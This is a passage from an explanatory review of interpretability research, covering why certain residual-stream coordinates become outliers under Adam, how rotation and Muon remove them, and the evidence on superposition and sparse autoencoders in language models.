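The models that described their own insecure code suggest that a model's reports can match its behaviour, but other reports don't. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, although the trace of its computation showed a different method. Its description is the one in school textbooks, so it may have learned the explanation from text about arithmetic and the method from doing sums. In HERO'S JOURNEY, low scores for stating a rule have at least two possible causes, and the scores alone don't show which applies. A model may have succeeded by copying and had no rule to report, or it may have used a rule that it couldn't put into words.

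Models can also work out what to do and then fail to do it, as GPT-5.4-mini often did. Zheng and colleagues compared the games with direct questions, in which the model only had to name the right object or sequence of steps. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on the questions was 0.27 higher than its score in the games for rules about extra steps, and 0.10 higher for rules about objects, even though the games gave partial credit for later attempts. Qwen3.5-27B had a similar gap for rules about objects, but for rules about extra steps it did better in the games than on the questions, perhaps because it could explore in the games.

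People show this gap too, even with rules they have known since childhood. Studdiford and Lupyan cite an earlier experiment in which people who could correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many of those who got it right still said 798 was less even than 400.

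## Does a transformer's design or training single out particular directions?

A transformer's design singles out the individual neurons in its MLPs, but not the coordinates of its residual stream. Training usually singles out some of those coordinates anyway. In many language models, a few of them reach values far larger than the rest. The main suspected cause is Adam, the algorithm most developers use to adjust the weights. These large coordinates needn't represent anything a rule would use. The way the rest of the network uses a direction can also single it out, and such a direction needn't align with any coordinate.

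### Why the stream's coordinates should mean nothing

Attention heads and MLPs read from the residual stream through one matrix and write to it through another. If h is the stream, a component reads W_in h, computes some result m from it, and adds W_out m:

h′ = h + W_out m

Now take any rotation R, and let Rᵀ be the rotation that undoes it. Rotate the starting vectors, replace every reading matrix W_in with W_in Rᵀ, and replace every writing matrix W_out with R W_out. The stream is now Rh, and the component reads

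(W_in Rᵀ)(R h) = W_in h

This is exactly what it read before, so it computes the same m. After it writes, the stream is

R h + R W_out m = R(h + W_out m) = R h′

The stream is therefore a rotated copy of what it would have been, both after this layer and after every later one. The matrix that produces the logits also has Rᵀ built in, which undoes the rotation, so the predictions are identical. Normalisation, the rescaling step in each layer, is mostly unaffected too, because it divides the stream by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change.

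The original network and all its rotated versions have the same training loss, so storing a feature along a single coordinate doesn't lower the loss. We would expect features to lie in arbitrary directions. In a stream of d numbers, a feature would then contribute about 1/√d of its strength to each coordinate.

The argument fails for neurons, because the ReLU acts on each one separately. It turns the values (2, −1) into (2, 0). But if we first rotate them by 45 degrees, to (2.12, 0.71), the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (2, −1) again. We can still reorder the neurons, or double everything going into a neuron and halve its output weights, without changing what the network computes, but these changes keep the same axes. The design therefore gives us reason to expect features to line up with neurons, though they often don't.

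### Outlier coordinates

Real models don't fit this picture of the residual stream. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers certain coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why such large values line up with coordinates. They examined a model with 200 million weights and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

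The cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

kurtosis = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / (mean of (x − μ)²)²

Here the x's are the coordinates of the stream at one token and μ is their average. A Gaussian, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. If every feature lies in a random direction, the coordinates should look like draws from a Gaussian, so their kurtosis should be about 3.

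Suppose we draw 1,280 coordinates from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their squares average about 1 and their fourth powers about 3, which gives a kurtosis of 3. Now replace one coordinate with the value 20, whose square is 400 and whose fourth power is 160,000:

mean of squares ≈ (1,279 + 400) / 1,280 ≈ 1.312

mean of fourth powers ≈ (3 × 1,279 + 160,000) / 1,280 ≈ 128

kurtosis ≈ 128 / 1.312² ≈ 74

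A random rotation spreads the 20 across all the coordinates, at about 20/√1,280, or 0.56, in each. No coordinate stands out any more, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. In the real model too, the kurtosis was far above 3 in most layers and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, even though the rotated vectors contain the same information.

A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the coordinates are special in some way, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that they aren't, because features aligned with the coordinates would also produce it if their strengths followed a bell curve. We also can't learn much about most of the coordinates from a high value. In the example, one coordinate raises the kurtosis to 74 while the other 1,279 are still random, so a model could have very high kurtosis even if nearly all its features lay in arbitrary directions.

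Outliers make it harder to store activations in less memory. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Spread over the range from −20 to 20, these values are nearly 3 apart, so most of the ordinary coordinates in the example would round to zero. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) solved this by rotating trained language models, which removes the outliers from the stream without changing the output. Its 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B kept 99 per cent of the original's performance on tasks for which the prompt gave no examples. This confirms that the rotation argument applies to large models in practice.

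### Eliminating the suspects

If the architecture doesn't favour any coordinate of the stream, something else must. Elhage and colleagues first tested normalisation. The standard version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the choice of axes. They replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the average and has a single scale α for all coordinates:

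xᵢ → α xᵢ / RMS(x)

A rotation doesn't change RMS(x), the square root of the average squared coordinate. The new models performed as well as the old ones, but the outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme.

Another suggestion was that outliers come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose some of it when adding numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated a trained model and all its matrices, as in the argument above. If the model depended on its coordinates for precision, its loss should have risen noticeably. The loss was about 3.02, and the rotation changed it by less than training from different random starting weights would have.

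Rounding could still have mattered during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every component read from the stream through the same rotation and wrote back through its inverse. The heads and MLPs therefore all used the same set of axes, which differed from the stream's. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had a different rotation, so no two components had the same axes.

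Both models learned as well as an ordinary one, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. In the shared rotation model, the activations still had outliers along the axes that the components used, and these were about as extreme as in an ordinary model. With independent rotations, only slight traces of outliers remained, mainly in the early layers. Large outliers seem to build up only when many layers work along the same axes.

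These results make rounding an unlikely cause, since a model that needed its coordinates for precision should have trained worse when every component had different axes. They also show that a transformer can work without special coordinates, so the outliers look like a side effect of training. The researchers provisionally attributed them to Adam, the strongest remaining influence that depends on the axes, but said an unknown mechanism might also contribute.

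### How Adam could favour coordinates

The simplest training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which gives the effect of each weight on the loss. Adam divides the change to each weight by a measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been:

change = −η m / (√v + ε)

For each weight, m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. The learning rate η sets the overall size of the step, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

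Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Leaving out the minus sign that makes both algorithms lower the loss, SGD's step is proportional to (3, 1). Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), because m/√v is 1 for any positive gradient on that step. Along axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83). SGD's step is proportional to this gradient, so its direction hasn't changed. Adam's first step is again proportional to (1, 1), but in the original coordinates this is (1.41, 0), a different direction. Training with Adam therefore depends on which axes the computer uses to store the weights. This fits the shared rotation experiment, where the outliers appeared along the axes in which the components' weights were stored.

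In 2024, two researchers tested the hypothesis directly by training the same small model with each algorithm. The model had 12 million weights and was trained on simple children's stories. With Adam, its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With SGD, it stayed at about zero, even though the researchers kept training until the loss matched that of the Adam model. This took SGD about 16 times as many steps, so the two runs differed in more than the treatment of coordinates. The result is still good evidence that Adam causes the outliers in a model of this size.

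### Training a larger model without outliers

In a larger model, replacing Adam wasn't enough. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion weights, mostly using an algorithm named Muon. As *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains, Adam rescales each weight separately, while Muon works on the gradient of a whole matrix at once. Any such gradient G can be written as

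G = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V contain matched pairs of directions and Σ contains the strength of each pair. Muon's step is approximately U Vᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal. If we rotate the gradient to R G, the step becomes R U Vᵀ, the same step rotated, so Muon doesn't favour the stored coordinates.

Park and colleagues made two other changes. They replaced the separate scales in normalisation with a single scale, much as Elhage and colleagues had. They also kept Adam for the embeddings, because Muon would have slowed training there, and added a learned matrix after the embedding and another before the output to spread any resulting outliers across coordinates. They then measured excess kurtosis after training on 100 billion tokens:

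| Training algorithm | Single scale in normalisation | Extra embedding matrices | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | no | no | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | no | no | 1,575.12 |
| Muon throughout | no | no | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | no | yes | 703.23 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | yes | no | 66.69 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | yes | yes | 0.04 |

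Removing Adam completely reduced excess kurtosis by 80 per cent, to 361, which is still very high. The separate scales in normalisation are the obvious remaining candidate for the cause. Elhage and colleagues removed these scales but kept Adam, so their experiment shows that the scales aren't necessary for outliers, but doesn't rule them out as a cause. The two results are compatible if either Adam or the separate scales can produce outliers without the other. The table doesn't include Muon throughout with a single scale, which would have tested this explanation more directly.

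With all three changes, the model stayed free of outliers over a trillion tokens of training. In the shorter runs, its average score on ten benchmarks was 41.4, compared with 41.5 for the model trained with Adam. This supports the view that outliers are unnecessary for good performance. But the researchers tested only one model size and made few comparisons with other algorithms that don't rescale each weight separately.

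It is still unclear how Adam's step-by-step adjustments turn a few coordinates into outliers, or how much each cause contributes in the largest models. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that a redesigned transformer block without normalisation also reduced outliers, without making training slower or less stable. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that removing normalisation eliminates outliers but harms performance or stability.

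### An outlier need not stand for a concept

A coordinate 20 times larger than the others may act more like a constant that helps the network run than a representation of something important about the text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes extreme values that appear in the same few coordinates, mainly at the first token or at punctuation-like separators, and hardly vary. An attention head's weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. Many such heads attend mostly to the first token, called an attention sink, and the extreme values help produce this pattern. When researchers gave a network adjustable constants in its attention for the same purpose, the extreme values didn't form.

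Outliers can also control the size of the other coordinates. Normalisation divides every coordinate by RMS(x), so one huge coordinate makes all the others smaller. In the example with 1,280 coordinates, changing one to 100 raises RMS(x) from 1 to about 3, which shrinks the others to about a third of their normal size. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* proposes that outliers serve this purpose in real models. It also found that the separate scales in normalisation tend to be small for outlier coordinates, so an outlier shrinks the rest but then has little effect of its own. This wouldn't be possible with a single shared scale, which may be one reason why switching to one reduced kurtosis so much for Park and colleagues.

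Attention sinks don't require outliers, though. Park and colleagues found that their outlier-free model still had sinks, but produced them with moderate values spread over many coordinates. So one model can use a few conspicuous coordinates for a behaviour that another model produces without them.

Some outliers may still carry information about the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) says that extreme values in large models mostly don't depend on the input, but it also cites earlier work that linked outliers in smaller models to how often tokens occur in the training data. The two researchers who compared Adam with SGD mentioned early signs that some directions found by sparse autoencoders line up with outlier coordinates. Probes and interventions can test whether a particular outlier represents a property of the text, as they can for any other direction.

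### Directions that matter because of their function

"Privileged" can therefore mean several things:

- **By architecture:** an operation in the network treats some axes differently from others, as the ReLU does with neurons. Rotating the neurons changes what the network computes.
- **By the optimiser:** the training algorithm treats some axes differently, as Adam does with the coordinates in which weights are stored. One can rotate the resulting outliers away in the finished model without changing its output.
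- **By function:** other parts of the network read a direction or respond to it more than to most directions. If one rotates the whole network, the direction rotates with it and keeps its function.

The directions that represent a rule's variables need not stand out except in how the network uses them. Examples are the directions for the waves in modular addition and for the squares in the Othello networks. One of the Othello networks stored two boards that were nearly rotated copies of each other. Examining outlier coordinates would not be a reliable way to find such variables.

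In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a larger set of such directions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions that make the company's Claude models more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the stream h affects the final stream at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

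J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying J by the matrix that produces the logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts is meant to pick out directions that could lead to a word in many contexts. There are more of these directions than dimensions, so together they could describe almost any activation. The researchers therefore looked at the few that were strongly active at a time, typically about 25. These accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the stream.

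In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It said "soccer", but when they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, it said "rugby". They also extracted vectors for many concepts and split each into a part made from these word directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6 or 7 per cent of the vector's variance. Yet swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for a change of the same size to the remainder.

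This result is partly due to the researchers choosing the directions for their effect on the model's words. Other tests depend less on that choice. In the middle layers, the next MLP responded about ten times as strongly to the word directions as to random ones, but it responded to the directions written by single neurons about as strongly as to random ones. The researchers also found attention heads that pass the word directions from one position to another with little distortion. When they randomly rotated the whole set of directions, which preserves the angles between them, even the heads best suited to the rotated set passed them on much less accurately. This suggests that the word directions are special because of how they fit the model's weights, not just because of the angles between them.

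Some of the directions seem to hold the intermediate steps of a calculation. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the direction for "nine" was prominent in the middle layers and the one for "seven" in later layers. In a test of grammar, however, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but the direction for "adjective" became prominent only when the researchers asked it to name the part of speech. Removing the most active word directions also barely affected its ability to judge whether sentences are grammatical, while the most extensive removal reduced its accuracy on questions that require two steps of reasoning to nearly zero. A model can evidently follow a grammatical pattern without using the directions it would use to name it, so a search limited to those directions would miss some of the rules it follows.

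The method also covers only single-token concepts, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. The researchers regard their directions as an approximation. In some layers, the MLPs responded even more strongly to certain directions from a sparse autoencoder.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a reference direction that changes with every prediction, namely the direction the output matrix uses to score the token the model is about to predict. Guda removed this direction from the residual streams of 18 models and sorted the remaining directions by how much they varied between prompts. In ten of the models, scrambling the most variable group changed the output almost immediately, while scrambling the next group typically took effect several tokens later.

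But the predicted token's direction was 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation, so removing it would have changed them very little. The delay may therefore depend on how variable the directions are and have little to do with the prediction. Guda acknowledges that the study didn't test other tokens as the reference. Repeating the analysis with an unrelated token's direction would show whether the predicted token's direction is special.

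## Do models store more features than they have dimensions?

Small networks trained on sparse data store more features than they have dimensions, and researchers can see exactly how. Large language models probably do too, but the evidence is mostly indirect because nobody has a list of their features. Sparse autoencoders, the main tool for finding those features, don't reliably show how many there are.

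Language models store more features than they have dimensions in one limited sense. A model has a vector for each of tens of thousands of tokens, usually in a residual stream of a few thousand dimensions, and it can tell the tokens apart. This is easy because each position holds only one token. Features that can be active at the same time, such as a text's language, topic and tone, are harder to store.

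### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when superposition appears. Each input x is a list of n numbers, the strengths of n features. A number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a vector h of only m numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

h = Wx

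x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a list of constants, the biases. Training tries to make the output match the input. It minimises the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance Iᵢ of the feature, added up over all features and inputs:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

If two directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up some of the other, an error that researchers call interference.

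Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features, gives each its own dimension and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the number it keeps depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always on, the network kept two and dropped three. When each was zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

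In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, neighbours overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31, and the others by cos 144°, or −0.81. If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive readings, but it also lowers the reading for feature 1 to 0.69. Lengthening the directions to about 1.2 can correct this, because it multiplies every reading by 1.45. With a bias of −0.45, the output is then 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the other four.

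The same settings give wrong answers when two features are on:

| Features on, at strength 1 | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

When two neighbouring features are on together, each adds to the other's reading, so the network overstates both. When features 1 and 3 are on together, the network outputs neither of them and outputs feature 2 instead, although it is off. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to exactly the direction of feature 2, at 0.62 of its strength, so no decoder could tell this case from feature 2 being on alone at 0.62. The bias also distorts single features that are only weakly on, so that a strength of 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

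Sparse features rarely interfere with each other, because two or more are rarely active at once. With five independent features, two or more are active in 8 per cent of inputs if each is active 10 per cent of the time, and in 81 per cent if each is active half the time.

### From dropping features to packing them

The change from dropping features to packing them is sudden. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension and each is either 0 or 1. The network can represent them in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are 1, because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for each.

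If each feature is on independently with probability p, storing both in one dimension gives an average squared error of 2p². Storing only one and always answering 0 for the other gives an error of p. Storing both therefore gives a lower error when p is below 1/2. As p falls past 1/2, the best weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1).

Elhage and colleagues calculated the losses for their own version, in which strengths vary and one feature can matter more than the other. They found the same kind of jump, which also appeared in the networks they trained.

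The example also shows that a poor linear probe score is weak evidence that a feature is missing. The best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each of the two features, however rare they are. The ReLU decoder explains 99 per cent when each feature is on 1 per cent of the time.

In larger toy models the features also settle into neat groups. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

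Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the feature's direction vector and Ŵᵢ is that vector scaled to length 1. A feature that overlaps no other scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon scores 2/5. In networks trained with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions like these. Opposite pairs were the usual arrangement over a wide range of sparsity.

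The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. The networks tended to put features that were often active together at right angles, and features that were never active together in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this tidy geometry was specific to their toy model. Shi and colleagues report that other losses and kinds of data produce different shapes.

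### How many features fit?

Two dimensions make superposition look costlier than it is in a large network. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between different directions, counting each pair twice, add up to at least

n(n − m) / m

The lower bound is 7.5 for the pentagon, which meets it exactly, so its typical overlap is about 0.61. For Bricken and colleagues' 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the typical overlap could be as small as 0.04 under the same formula.

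Small overlaps can still add up when many features are on. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculated how many dimensions are enough if the directions are random. Leaving out noise, the condition is

m ≥ (2k / ε²) × ln(2n / δ)

where k is the number of features on at once, ε is the largest acceptable error in a reading, and δ is the probability of failure. Suppose ten of 100,000 features are on, with strengths of at most 1, and we want every reading to be within 0.5 of the truth 99 per cent of the time. About 1,350 dimensions are enough. A million features would need only about 180 more, but having 20 features on at once would double the requirement.

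The number of features active at once, k, therefore limits storage much more than the total number of features does. This guarantee holds for typical combinations of features, but a single linear decoder that works for every possible combination needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly with the square of k. A trained network's directions also needn't be random, so the formula shows that models have room for many more features than dimensions, but it doesn't show that they use that room.

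### Evidence from language models

Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence that models store more features than they have dimensions, because rotations and accidents of training can also produce them. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough dimensions for every feature. Even in these networks, random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron, and training can leave them there.

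Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide better evidence. If a model stores many features in superposition and only a few are active at once, an SAE should be able to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary, and SAEs do this fairly well. But the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so an SAE with 64 times as many directions as the layer has dimensions doesn't show that the model has that many features.

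A different argument is based on the predictable fall in loss as models get larger. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a toy model to connect this with superposition. In weak superposition, the network represents only the more common features. Its loss comes mainly from the features it leaves out, so how the loss falls with width depends on how common those features are.

In strong superposition, the network represents nearly all features, and the loss comes from interference between them. Two random directions in m dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/m on average, so the loss should fall as 1/m, where m is the network's width.

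Shi and colleagues report that the loss of openly available language models fell in proportion to 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. They treated tokens as the features and also found the expected kind of overlap in the matrix that turns the stream into token scores.

This evidence suggests strong superposition, but other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. Shi and colleagues also point out that measurements on one matrix don't establish what limits the loss in the rest of the network. A stronger test would be to change the interference directly and check whether the loss changes with it.

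### Storing features and computing with them

Storing features only requires that they can be read back. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as whether a text is both in French and about cooking. If it does this with fewer neurons than new features, it is computing in superposition.

Hänni and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, proved that a layer can compute whether both features are on for every pair of features at once. Each feature is 0 or 1, and each neuron receives a random subset of them and has a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two of its features are on. To check a particular pair, we average the neurons that receive both. Other features sometimes activate those neurons too, but if few are on at once, the average is still nearly right. We can conclude little from the proof about networks of realistic size, because the number of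 neurons it requires grows with the eighth power of log₂ n, where n is the number of features. For a million features, that power is about 25 billion.

Adler and Shavit proved that computing results takes many more neurons than storing them takes dimensions. Their proof covers networks of fixed depth that can be set to compute any chosen list of such pairs. Leaving out constant factors, a million results take about 20 dimensions to store and at least 4,500 neurons to compute. A single specialised computation may need fewer neurons, but we can't infer how many features a layer can compute from how many it stores.

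Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions by training a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. This normally takes two ReLU neurons per input, but the network shared its neurons among several inputs.

In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported what looked like a larger example and called it compressed computation. They trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the rest.

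Bhagat and colleagues found a different explanation. The network had a fixed random embedding and a connection that bypassed the neurons. Because of these, its task was equivalent to producing

ReLU(f) + Mf

where f is the list of features and M mixes them together linearly. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Their curves come from single training runs, and they haven't fully explained how the network exploits the mixing. Even so, the low loss was not good evidence that the network computed 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

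Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim then changed the loss. On the task without mixing, a network trained with squared errors handled half of the 100 features and dropped the others. When they instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes a few large errors far more than many small ones, the network handled all of them.

Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. This network seems to compute in superposition, although its outputs were about a fifth too small. Language models train with a different loss on far more complicated tasks, so it is unclear whether they find similar solutions.

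### Do language models treat features differently from mixtures?

If a language model computes in superposition, interference between features would build up from layer to layer unless the model suppressed it, and the model would have to do this without suppressing real features. It should therefore respond more to a change along one feature's direction than to a change of the same size spread over two, which researchers can test.

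Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). In the main experiment, they took activations from the second layer of Gemma-2-9B and gradually turned them towards a chosen direction without changing their length. They measured how far this moved the activations near the end of the network. Small turns had almost no effect. The researchers recorded the angle at which the effect passed a threshold, for two directions separately and for mixtures of the two.

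Let u and v be the sizes of the changes along the two directions, each as a fraction of what that direction needs by itself to reach the threshold. The researchers fitted the mixtures that just reached it to

uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

If p is 2, this is a circle, and an even mixture has to be only as large as a change along one direction. If p is above 2, the mixture has to be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is about 1.05 for p = 2.3 and at most 1.41.

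Some of the candidate directions came from pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Others came from an SAE or from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with large effects on later layers.

| Directions | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between paired prompts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Most active SAE directions | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
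| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The result for paired prompts also held in five other language models, at several layers and with other measures of the effect. When the researchers rotated those directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

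The effect is small, but the true features might show a larger one. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for those features, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with them. So we might expect a value of 2.3 in a language model if the directions are only roughly right.

This is good evidence that the models treat these directions specially, but weaker evidence for superposition. The paired prompts covered only 33 concepts, far fewer than the model has dimensions. A network that gave every feature its own dimension and ignored small values could also have p above 2.

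The researchers argue that p has to be above 2 for a network to single out more directions than it has dimensions. Superposition therefore requires this result, but other causes could also produce it. They also acknowledge that the resistance to small changes may reflect general robustness rather than error correction. In preliminary searches for directions with a high p, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

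### Dictionaries for random networks

The strongest doubts about SAEs concern whether the model uses the directions they find. Researchers often judge an SAE by automated interpretability scores. A language model describes each direction, and a model then uses the description to predict where the direction is active in other passages. A high score means these predictions are accurate.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on anything the model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, SAEs for the random copies had similar interpretability scores to SAEs for the trained models and reconstructed activations about as well. A control in which each token received a new random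 vector every time it appeared scored near chance, so the scores apparently measure regularities in the text that even a random network preserves.

In the trained models, later layers had more SAE directions that responded to a range of tokens, whereas in the random copies, most directions responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. So some SAE directions in trained models seem to reflect learned computation, but an average interpretability score doesn't show how many.

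Bricken and colleagues had found that these scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. This fits the newer results, where the random copies of the smallest models scored relatively low and the gap between trained and random models narrowed with size. An SAE study of chess models also found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts are already sparse in the text.

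The finding weakens the case for superposition as well as for SAEs. If a sparse dictionary can reconstruct a random network's activations about as well as a trained network's, successful reconstruction can't show that training has packed learned features together. The finding isn't evidence against superposition, though. Heap and colleagues suggest that the inputs may already be in superposition and that random layers may preserve it. They demonstrated this by squeezing three sparse features into two dimensions and passing them through a random network.

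Some of an SAE's success can also come from its random starting directions. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard tests.

### Changing seeds and sizes

Dictionaries also change with the random seed, as earlier experiments showed, and with size. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "scientist" direction that splits into separate directions for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger SAE. If both dictionaries describe the same layer, we can't find the number of features just by counting directions.

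Splitting need not be a mistake. Greenspan and colleagues compare it to describing a physical system at finer resolution, where a broad category and its members can both be real. Differences between two SAEs trained with different seeds are harder to defend, because the SAEs have the same size and data, so neither gives a finer description than the other.

In theory, such disagreements can arise because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Shi and colleagues cite proofs that the best SAE solutions recover the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity, and other proofs that a modified SAE will recover them if the activations have a particular structure. Nobody can easily check whether a language model meets those conditions. Unstable dictionaries therefore make features harder to identify, but they are weak evidence about whether superposition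 exists.

### Circles and surfaces

Some features may take up more than one direction. The networks that do modular addition store each number as a point on a circle, and language models store numbers on something like a helix. Shi and colleagues cite other quantities in language models that vary along curved surfaces, and concepts that take up several dimensions.

If a model represents the twelve hours as points on a circle, an SAE could use one direction for each hour, which gives twelve directions in two dimensions. Researchers could count these as twelve features in superposition, or as a single feature with twelve values if they regard the hour as one variable.

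Of the twelve directions, those for neighbouring hours have an overlap of 0.87. This overlap is useful because the hours themselves are close, whereas in the pentagon overlap only causes error.

The two descriptions may be compatible. Prieto and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, trained toy models on correlated features. Some of the features formed clusters and circles like those in language models, and their overlaps helped the network reconstruct them. Circles can therefore arise from packing related features into limited space. How much superposition there is then depends on whether we count a circle as one feature or count each of its points.

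### Do newer dictionaries help?

A standard SAE calculates the strengths of all its directions in one step, which limits what it can recover when several overlapping features are on. Vompa proposes an SAE that corrects its first estimate. It reconstructs the activation from its estimated strengths, measures what is left over, adjusts the strengths, keeps only the largest, and repeats.

In the pentagon, this correction works for some pairs of features but not others. With directions of length 1 and no bias, if features 1 and 2 are on, the first reading of each is 1.31. Keeping the two largest readings and repeating the correction changes both to 0.90, then 1.03, then 0.99, approaching the correct value of 1. If features 1 and 3 are on, the method wrongly identifies feature 2, because the activation is identical to one in which only feature 2 is on.

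Vompa argues that transformers could make similar repeated corrections across their layers, and so could store features too densely for a standard SAE to recover. If so, some SAE failures would be a sign of more superposition. Vompa also found that feature strengths in language models fall off steeply, which favours a related method that repeatedly finds the strongest remaining feature and subtracts it.

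These methods improve the estimated strengths for a given dictionary, but they don't by themselves make the dictionary consistent across seeds or turn a set of directions back into a circle. Greenspan and colleagues describe another new design, the Matryoshka SAE, as partly intended to control splitting, but they don't test whether it does.

According to Shi and colleagues, showing that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions would require recovering more features than dimensions from that layer, with one decoder and to a stated accuracy. Even a perfectly stable dictionary wouldn't be enough. The test is easy in a toy model, because the researcher chose the features and knows their strengths on every input. In a language model, the researcher would first need a way to measure thousands of features without relying on the dictionary being tested.

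## Are individual neurons a better basis than learned dictionaries?

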